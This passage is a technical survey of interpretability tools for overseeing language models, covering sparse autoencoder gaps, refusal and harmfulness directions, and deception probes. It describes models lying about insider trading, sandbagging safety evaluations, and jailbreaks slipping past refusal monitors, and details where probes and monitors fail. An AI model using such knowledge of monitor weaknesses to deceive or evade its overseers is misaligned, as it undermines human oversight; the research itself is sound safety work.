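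The average over tokens may be the wrong measure for oversight. An overseer may care most about something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens, such as a plan to tamper with one particular safeguard, and a dictionary that covers 79% of occurrences may still lack a feature for it. Such a plan would probably also involve more common concepts, and Templeton and colleagues did find features for secrecy, biding one's time and biological weapons. But such general features also fire on novels and news reports, so an alarm based on them would have to separate the rare case from many harmless ones.

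### What rebuilt activations preserve

Researchers usually measure a dictionary by how well it rebuilds activations, which avoids the problem of counting concepts. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in activations with fewer than 300 active features per token. That figure is not the share of concepts they captured, because strong, common concepts contribute more to the variance than faint or rare ones.

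OpenAI tried to measure the effect on the model itself. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Their autoencoder uses a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. They also changed the training to prevent dead features, and only 7% were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

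They then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, and it predicted the next token about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A more common way to score the same test makes the dictionary look almost perfect. It compares the damage from using rebuilt activations with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, Gao and colleagues report that the GPT-4 dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss. In an invented example, if a model's prediction loss were 2.0 normally, 2.18 with rebuilt activations and 12 with zeros, the score would be (12 − 2.18) ÷ (12 − 2), or 98.2%. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute because zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor copy scores well.

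The 10% figure shows that the part of the activations the dictionary missed mattered for the model's predictions, even though the dictionary had 16 million features and the test altered only one layer. It doesn't mean that the dictionary held a tenth of GPT-4's concepts, or that the model lost nine-tenths of its abilities. Prediction loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

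Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. A dictionary of fixed size will therefore tend to be less accurate as models grow.

### What is left over

The difference between a real activation and its rebuilt copy is also a list of numbers, so researchers can study it directly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines this error in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to find out how much of it consists of ordinary features that the dictionary had not learned.

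The test relies on a missing feature leaving a recognisable error. If the dictionary has the bridge feature but no fog feature, it rebuilds the activation (2, 3, 2) from the previous section as 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.6, 2). The fog direction is (0, 0.28, 0.96). The bridge direction has a zero in third place, so only fog contributes to the activation's third number, and dividing that number by 0.96 gives the strength of fog, about 2.08. Multiplying the fog direction by 2.08 gives (0, 0.58, 2), which is close to the error. Each step only multiplies by fixed numbers, so a linear map (a set of weighted sums) can predict this kind of error from the original activation.

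Engels and colleagues fitted such maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. The maps predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. Predicting only the size of the error on each token was much easier. A single weighted sum of the activation's numbers accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in size in most cases, and for more than 90% in many.

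The part that a linear map could predict looked more like missing features than the rest did. New autoencoders trained separately on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. A language model could also explain the features from the linear part slightly better than those from the nonlinear part. These differences are small, so the split probably doesn't cleanly separate missing concepts from something else.

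Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The size of a small dictionary's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicted the larger dictionary's error well. One reason is that as the dictionary grows, the linear part of the error shrinks while the nonlinear part stays about the same on each token, so a token with a large nonlinear error is hard to rebuild at every size. Rare concepts may also contribute, because in the frequency example, doubling the dictionary from 12 million to 24 million features covers only about 3 percentage points more of the occurrences. A text full of rare concepts would therefore remain hard to rebuild.

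Both groups found that the error seems to level off above zero. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the autoencoder as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining compute. With C = 1, the formula gives 0.146, so an autoencoder that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still leave almost 15% of the variance unexplained. The second term halves only when compute grows by a factor of about 3,800, and the 0.09 never shrinks.

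The height of this floor is uncertain. Another formula from the same group, fitted to autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, gives about 0.18 with 128 features active per token and 0.16 with 512. Engels and colleagues also found a floor when they held the number of active features at about 60 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Allowing more active features lowered the nonlinear error, and larger dictionaries also lowered it slightly in some other layers. All of these floors are extrapolated from trained dictionaries.

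Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor could partly be unstructured noise, which would contain no concepts. But when Engels and colleagues put the nonlinear error back into the model alongside the rebuilt activation, predictions improved about as much as the error's size would suggest. The model therefore seems to use the error, whether or not it contains anything a person would call a concept. A better method for choosing which features to activate barely reduced the nonlinear error.

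An autoencoder may also miss some concepts because of how the model arranges them in its activations. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each autoencoder design can only pick out certain arrangements of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything past its threshold. If a model stored people's ages along one direction, with teenagers between 2 and 3 and adults above 3, a feature along that direction that fired on teenagers would also fire on adults. TopK allows the same number of active features for every input, which is a problem because some concepts need more dimensions than others.

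The group built an autoencoder that instead compares each activation with learned examples and can vary the number of active features. On artificial data, it isolated a concept that the ReLU and JumpReLU designs could not. They also tested it on an image model and on a small language model trained on artificial languages. These experiments do not show how many of a commercial model's missing concepts have the wrong shape, but simply enlarging the dictionary would not be the natural remedy for those that do.

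### Dictionaries for one subject

If a dictionary misses concepts because they are rare, one solution is to train it on text where they are common. Suppose glandular fever comes up once in ten million tokens of general text and once in 20,000 tokens of medical text. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general dictionary would need roughly ten million working features to have an even chance of including it, and a medical dictionary would need about 20,000.

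O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with Google DeepMind's general-purpose dictionaries for the same models. The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. A linear map could predict less of their remaining error, which suggests they missed fewer ordinary features.

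The medical dictionaries' features were also more specific. Examples include one for infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) and one for the enzyme test that distinguishes some bacteria. For comparison, the researchers list features from the general dictionary, several of which tracked words such as "often" or "used". The examples show what kinds of feature each dictionary can contain, but not how common each kind is, because the researchers chose them. The test also suited the medical dictionaries, since nearly all of their training text was exam questions in a single format.

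O'Neill and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size could learn all the features a field requires. Variance explained has the same weakness for medicine as for general text. A better test would be to list diseases that the model can demonstrably describe and count how many the dictionary misses, as with the boroughs.

For oversight, the choice of training text may matter more than the choice of subject. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were not trained on text formatted as conversations between users and the model. A concept common in those conversations could have been too rare in the training data to get a feature. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on chats had features for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on general text did not. A company can therefore improve its coverage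 of a known area of concern by training on relevant text, without needing a billion features. But it has to know the area in advance, which gives up some of the method's advantage in finding unknown concepts.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

The borough count describes a single training run, and another run on the same activations could have given a different count.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if both their encoder weights and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of the features were shared for dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller dictionaries on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no match in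 any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses meaningful features that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 runs on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared more often than in the earlier result. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Several things could explain the difference, including the smaller dictionary and a looser test that compared only decoder directions.

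The features that did not reappear were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate. Many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. They were not random, because as a group they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divided that region into different directions, much as two maps can cover the same land with grids at different angles. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off near 8%.

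The same test can also check whether features reflect anything the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features almost disappeared. Automated explanations can score well on both trained and random models, so stability distinguishes the two more reliably.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation that fits much of this. They suppose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. The guarantee covers only features whose frequency exceeds some fixed multiple of the combined frequency of everything outside the dictionary. In the 1/rank example, even the most common concept is less than a quarter as frequent as the omitted concepts combined, so the theorem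 would guarantee very little. In the paper's simulations, autoencoders recovered far more than the theorem guarantees.

The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. More common features were more likely to have these matches, as the theory implies.

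The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. The group saw this with a feature for words beginning with "a", which became less reliable as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so splitting may come partly from allowing too few active features. It is unknown whether a larger dictionary for Claude would regain a single feature for San Francisco, since embedding models may behave differently from models that write text.

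Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues see them converging on a shared set of features. The measurements are compatible if training runs agree on frequent features and differ on rare ones, because a larger dictionary contains more rare features. Some of the boroughs may therefore be missing by chance and might appear in a dictionary from another run.

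Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several runs and kept those that reappeared most often. The resulting dictionary was more stable and explained nearly as much variance. Someone searching for rare dangers might want to keep the rarer features too, since a feature that appeared in only one run could be the only available way to detect its concept.

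## Refusal: reading a decision and the judgment behind it

Before a chat model writes a word, researchers can usually tell from its activations that it will refuse a request. They don't need a dictionary for this, because refusals are easy to collect and researchers can look directly for the direction that separates them from ordinary answers.

They record the activation at one layer for requests that the model refuses and for requests that it answers. They often use the last token of the prompt, which in a chat model is one of the formatting markers between the user's words and the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request and written nothing. They average the activations in each group, subtract, and divide by the length of the difference:

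r = (average when refusing − average when answering) ÷ length of that difference

The dot product of r with a new activation is its refusal score. Suppose there are two requests of each kind:

| Request | Activation | Score along r |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | (4, 2, 5) | 6.4 |
| Refused | (4, 0, 3) | 4.8 |
| Answered | (2, 1, 1) | 2.0 |
| Answered | (0, 1, −1) | −0.8 |

The average activation is (4, 1, 4) for refused requests and (1, 1, 0) for answered ones. Their difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The second number in r is 0 because its average is the same in both groups. Refused requests score 5.6 on average and answered ones 0.6, so a natural threshold is halfway between, at 3.1. A new request with the activation (3, 2, 3) scores 4.2, which predicts a refusal.

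Unlike a linear probe, the difference of averages has no weights to train, and researchers often calculate it from few examples. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 prompts of each kind, and some studies use only 32. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a direction found this way affects whether a model refuses, rather than only correlating with refusals.

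### One direction or several

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. A request may be incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals of unclear or impossible requests formed another.

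Overlaps of this size can make a detector miss refusals. In the example above, a refusal moves the average activation 5 units along r, which raises the score from 0.6 to 5.6. If another kind of refusal moves it just as far, but in a direction whose cosine similarity with r is 0.4, the score rises by only 2, to 2.6, and the detector misses a typical refusal of that kind. At a similarity of 0.5, it would miss about half of such refusals.

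The directions may overlap somewhat more than measured. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per group, and noise in such small averages makes directions look less alike than they are. But noise alone would not sort the directions by the reason for refusing.

The group also looked for sparse autoencoder features that fired more often on refused requests than on answered ones. A few features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as features for curt replies of "I don't understand" or for legal disclaimers. The separate directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of partly shared features. Some shared features were hard to name because an automated annotator described the same feature as being about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

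Even safety refusals may need more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes cones, each made up of all the combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights, and reports that every direction in such a cone influences refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. Several dozen features consistently influenced refusals across 200 harmful prompts, and they fell into loose groups by meaning. A single direction still seems to be a useful summary of safety refusals, though it seems to describe refusals in general poorly.

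### Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

Most studies of the refusal direction average over harmful and harmless requests rather than refused and answered ones. A well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the two ways of labeling requests almost coincide. The resulting direction could represent either the decision to refuse or the judgment that a request is harmful.

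The model's mistakes can separate the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for these requests lay closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or to those for correctly answered harmless ones. The result depended on the token:

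| Request | At the last token of the user's words | At the last token of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to answered requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

Activations at the end of the user's words thus reflected whether the request was harmful, and activations a few tokens later reflected what the model was about to do. The group calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

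Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so that test doesn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

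The harmfulness result is the stronger of the two. If that direction only produced refusals, it should have pushed the model towards "No", but it pushed the model away from that answer. The refusal result is weaker because "No" is itself a word of refusal, so a direction that promotes such words would keep the reply at "No" even if the underlying judgment changed. A reader of the group's forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked whether a direction that elicits "No" really represents declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may have only the shallow effect of eliciting refusal words.

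Later work has found similar separations in other settings. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined languages with little training text, in which models often fail to refuse harmful requests. The activations still represent these requests as harmful, so the paper attributes the failures to the step from judgment to action. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied attempts to overcome a model's refusals gradually over several messages. Harmfulness stayed easier to read than signals related to refusal, and the directions for the two were only weakly aligned. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal-related directions came from whether attacks succeeded, which only partly reflects refusal.

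The two concepts also look more separate in some layers than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found the harmfulness and refusal directions tightly coupled at mid-depth and furthest apart in the late layers. It reports a similar structure in five model families. A detector in the middle layers may therefore read a mixture of the two, even if its designers intended it to read only one.

Moving the detector deeper helps only up to a point. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that a model tends to refuse. On 200 requests of each kind, the best probe was at intermediate layer 13, with an AUROC of 0.858. The two groups were harder to separate in deeper layers, possibly because later activations have more to do with the coming reply, which is a refusal in both cases.

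### What a monitor misses if it reads only one

A monitor that reads only refusal misses successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The refusal score is low for these prompts, as it is for a harmless request such as one for a recipe. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. A monitor that read both signals could flag a request that the model represents as harmful but is about to answer.

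A monitor that reads only harmfulness would flag that request too, but it wouldn't show whether the model was about to answer or refuse. It would also miss harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, since their harmfulness score is low. The harmfulness reading is probably more useful to an overseer than the refusal reading, because the overseer can soon see from the reply whether the model refused.

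A direction named for refusal may track whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) derived its "refusal direction" from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The direction separated those groups cleanly at layer 11, but harmless requests that the model wrongly refused scored among the answered ones. In that respect, it behaved like a measure of harmfulness. Anyone who builds such a detector should test it on the model's mistakes, where refusal doesn't match harmfulness.

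Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness reading into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. Latent Guard flagged 75% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, and Llama Guard flagged 17.8%. All of these prompts were harmful, so the figures measure recall, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Latent Guard also did well at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused, which such a detector would get wrong. The harmfulness signal changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests.

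Latent Guard still missed a quarter of the persuasive prompts, and any such detector works only if the model has represented the request as harmful. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had not. The prompt spelled a dangerous word with the initials of other words and included an instruction to put them together and act on the result. The model computed the letters in parallel but did not combine them internally, so it did not represent the word until it had written it. Features for harmful requests became active only after that, so a monitor could not have detected a judgment of harm before the reply began. The model stopped complying at its next sentence.

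Models may not represent harm with a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied across categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post on the open model OLMo, also found that categories of harm did not converge on one direction. According to the post, a high AUROC on familiar data can be misleading, because a direction may pick up wording or sentence structure instead of harm.

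Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, feed into features for harmful requests in general, which feed into refusal features. They suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects them to a common refusal. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contain few refusal features, which supports this. A monitor built from examples of one kind of harm could therefore miss another, even when the model would refuse both.

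### Refusing because the model does not know

Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines questions that it lacks the information to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. It answered "Basketball" when they asked about Michael Jordan.

To find the difference, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the model's MLPs compute. Its 30 million features can therefore replace the MLPs, and researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the activation of others on a given prompt.

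The tracing suggested that the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features that is on by default, rather than triggered by uncertainty. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch the group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the group and let the model answer. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

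This mechanism can also produce wrong answers. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it said that it could not name one with confidence. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and treated that as evidence that it could answer.

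A monitor that reads a low "can't answer" signal can therefore conclude at most that the subject is familiar to the model, not that the model's answer is correct. A harmfulness reading would not help, because the question is harmless.

The account is also incomplete. The researchers expected that activating the "unfamiliar name" features would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but this was not enough. Their interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. More generally, they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. The Batkin and Karpathy cases show that the mechanism exists, but not what share of the model's wrong answers it causes.

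### Probes against features

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and sparse autoencoder features detect harmful intent at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled requests by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model would refuse them.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreak text to harmful requests and put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

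They expected features to do better on this unfamiliar data. A probe can use every number in the activation, including accidental cues, while a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to go wrong. The results went the other way:

| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
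| Best single feature | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on rebuilt activations | 0.002 below the first probe | 0.048 below the first probe |

The last row, for DeepMind's original dictionary, shows that the rebuilt activations had lost some of the relevant information. The loss hardly mattered on familiar requests but was visible on new ones. Training the dictionary further on real conversations closed only about half of the gap between features and probes.

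Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of features for it. This fits the evidence that models represent different harms along different directions. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that the dictionary missed or blurred the concepts it needed, which would explain why training on conversations helped.

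Features did help prepare the test. While looking for features that separated the two groups, the researchers found one for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They removed this difference and others like it before the comparison. This also helped the probes, which might otherwise have learned the same false cues and done worse on new data.

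DeepMind's team concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform the field and lowered the priority of research on them, though the company still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. The decision also rested on work elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that features were not consistently better than simple baselines at detecting concepts. According to *Position*, that study covered 113 tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

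*Position* accepts these results but disputes what follows from them. In each failed test, the researchers chose a concept in advance and used the dictionary to look for it. A probe has the advantage in such tests because it works on the full activation. Dictionaries have done better when researchers had to discover the concepts, such as those that predict that readers will click on a headline. A probe can't be trained for that task because nobody knows in advance what to label.

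The question marks in DeepMind's own work are an example, because nobody was looking for them. The advantage may still be only convenience, since Kantamneni and colleagues could also find false cues with simpler methods. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method was to read the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that DeepMind's experiment did not really test dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a detector that relies on a few understandable concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a gap this large suggests the dictionary lacked the right concepts.

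Marks also thought that discovering unknown problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He saw more value in cases where people know what they want to detect but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to label data that separates a model reporting what it believes from one reporting what it thinks the user believes. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into creating the data as into interpretability.

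## Intent to deceive: training a detector on examples of lying

A successful lie looks like an honest answer, so researchers cannot easily collect examples of lying or check a reading by looking at the model's reply, as they can with refusals. Instead, they usually instruct a model to deceive, record its activations, and train a linear probe to distinguish these activations from those recorded under an instruction to be honest.

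Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, built the best-known probe of this kind. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Strategic deception means systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. A model that repeats a common error or writes a villain's lines in a story makes false statements but does not deceive anyone in this sense.

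### Training the probe

The training examples come in pairs. Both examples in a pair contain the same true statement, which the researchers insert as the model's reply. One example follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "a deceptive person" instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method and explains why the method leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true and has to use whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

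The researchers take the activation at one layer for each remaining token. They rescale its numbers so that each has an average of zero and the same spread across the training data. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns an activation x into a probability p that the token came from the deceptive half:

s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b, and s is the raw score. With weights (1, −0.5, 2) and a bias of −1, the activation (1, 0, 1) gets a raw score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The activation (0.5, 1, 0) gets −1 and 0.27. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

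loss = average over tokens of [ −ln p if deceptive, −ln(1 − p) if honest ] + λ‖w‖²

If both tokens came from the deceptive half, the first contributes 0.13 to the loss and the second 1.31, so training changes the weights mainly to correct the second. The last term penalises large weights. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B, the Meta model that Apollo used, has 8,192 numbers, so a probe has many ways to fit a small set of statements by accident. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced Apollo's probe with λ set to 10.

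The detector scores a whole reply by averaging the scores of its tokens. This reduces the effect of a few unusual token scores, but it can also hide a brief lie. If ten tokens of a 200-token reply score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.75.

The reproduction set the detector's threshold using 1,000 exchanges from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. For a false positive rate of 1%, ten of them should score above the threshold. Few of these exchanges give a model any reason to lie, so the false positive rate may be higher on honest replies about fraud or in works of fiction.

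A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo and Yoo, 2025) found that deception probes performed near chance in early layers, did best in the middle and declined slightly after that. Tiwari and colleagues cite similar results for instructed lying, with a peak around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Apollo's probe reads layer 22 of 80.

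The training pairs are a poor basis for choosing the probe's layer. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Apollo's probe for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, its score on held-out pairs had already peaked at layer 4, where the probe may be detecting little more than the wording of the instruction. Like Apollo, they chose the layer using a separate set of role-play examples instead.

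### Concealed trades and deliberate failure

Apollo tested the probe on replies that the model wrote itself, in situations unlike the training pairs. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit it or lie. Another test covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. A third uses short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to lie.

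According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. Apollo also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. The probe transferred surprisingly well, given that it was trained on unfinished statements of simple facts.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the recall figure only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of harmless tokens scored above it, instead of 1% of harmless replies. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

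Short replies could produce an error in this direction. Suppose the harmless sample has 98 replies of 500 tokens, with every token scoring −2, and two replies of five tokens, with every token scoring 1 in one reply and 2 in the other. A threshold of −1 flags only 10 of the 49,010 tokens, far fewer than 1%, but it flags 2% of the replies. To flag only 1% of replies, the threshold has to rise above 1, and the detector then misses a lie with an average score of 0. The error did not affect the AUROC.

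Recall can be just as fragile for agents that use tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on such agents, and its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the true cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The probe was applied to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it must have picked up how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the evidence in a transcript, rather than Gemini's intent when it lied.

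### What the probe responds to

The labels in Apollo's training pairs indicate only which instruction the model received. A probe could separate the two halves of each pair by an intent to deceive, but also by the topic of deception, the role of a dishonest character, or an expectation that the statement will turn out false.

A detector's performance depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer and the facts each explained less than 3%, though the study compared only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model. On ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, Apollo's original wording gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721.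 Choosing the best instruction for each set after seeing the results gave 0.797.

Apollo's wording did worst on a set in which models contradict facts they know. It scored 0.374 there, meaning that honest replies tended to get higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Yet probes trained directly on examples from each set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained information that separated honest from dishonest replies in nearly every set, but a direction that worked for one kind of deception often failed for another.

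Natarajan and colleagues conclude that probes trained on pairs of instructions capture deceptive intent, and that there are several kinds of such intent. They also cite earlier findings that these probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, which is consistent with the probes detecting something broader than intent.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested several such signals on 8,916 replies from three models. Some replies were written as an ordinary assistant and others as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says by default, even if the character believed it. Most probes separated the true replies from the false ones, but a probe could have done this from the prompt alone, since only the characters gave false answers. So they placed both true and false answers after the character's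 prompt, and the AUROC of Apollo's probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

Three further tests separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the prompt makes the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer. In the third, only the false answer follows an instruction. For example, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and has a choice between the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]".

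The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones. Did-You-Lie, a probe from Cooney and colleagues, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it just lied.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | False answer likelier | Character believes false answer | False answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
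| Apollo, trained on facts | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, trained on role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most damaging result is in the last column. Apollo's main probe rated the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive in 83% of comparisons, and almost every other earlier probe also failed this test. The training pairs may partly explain this. They attach a true statement to an instruction to be deceptive, so the "deceptive" examples are also disobedient, at least when the truth of the statement becomes clear before the last five tokens.

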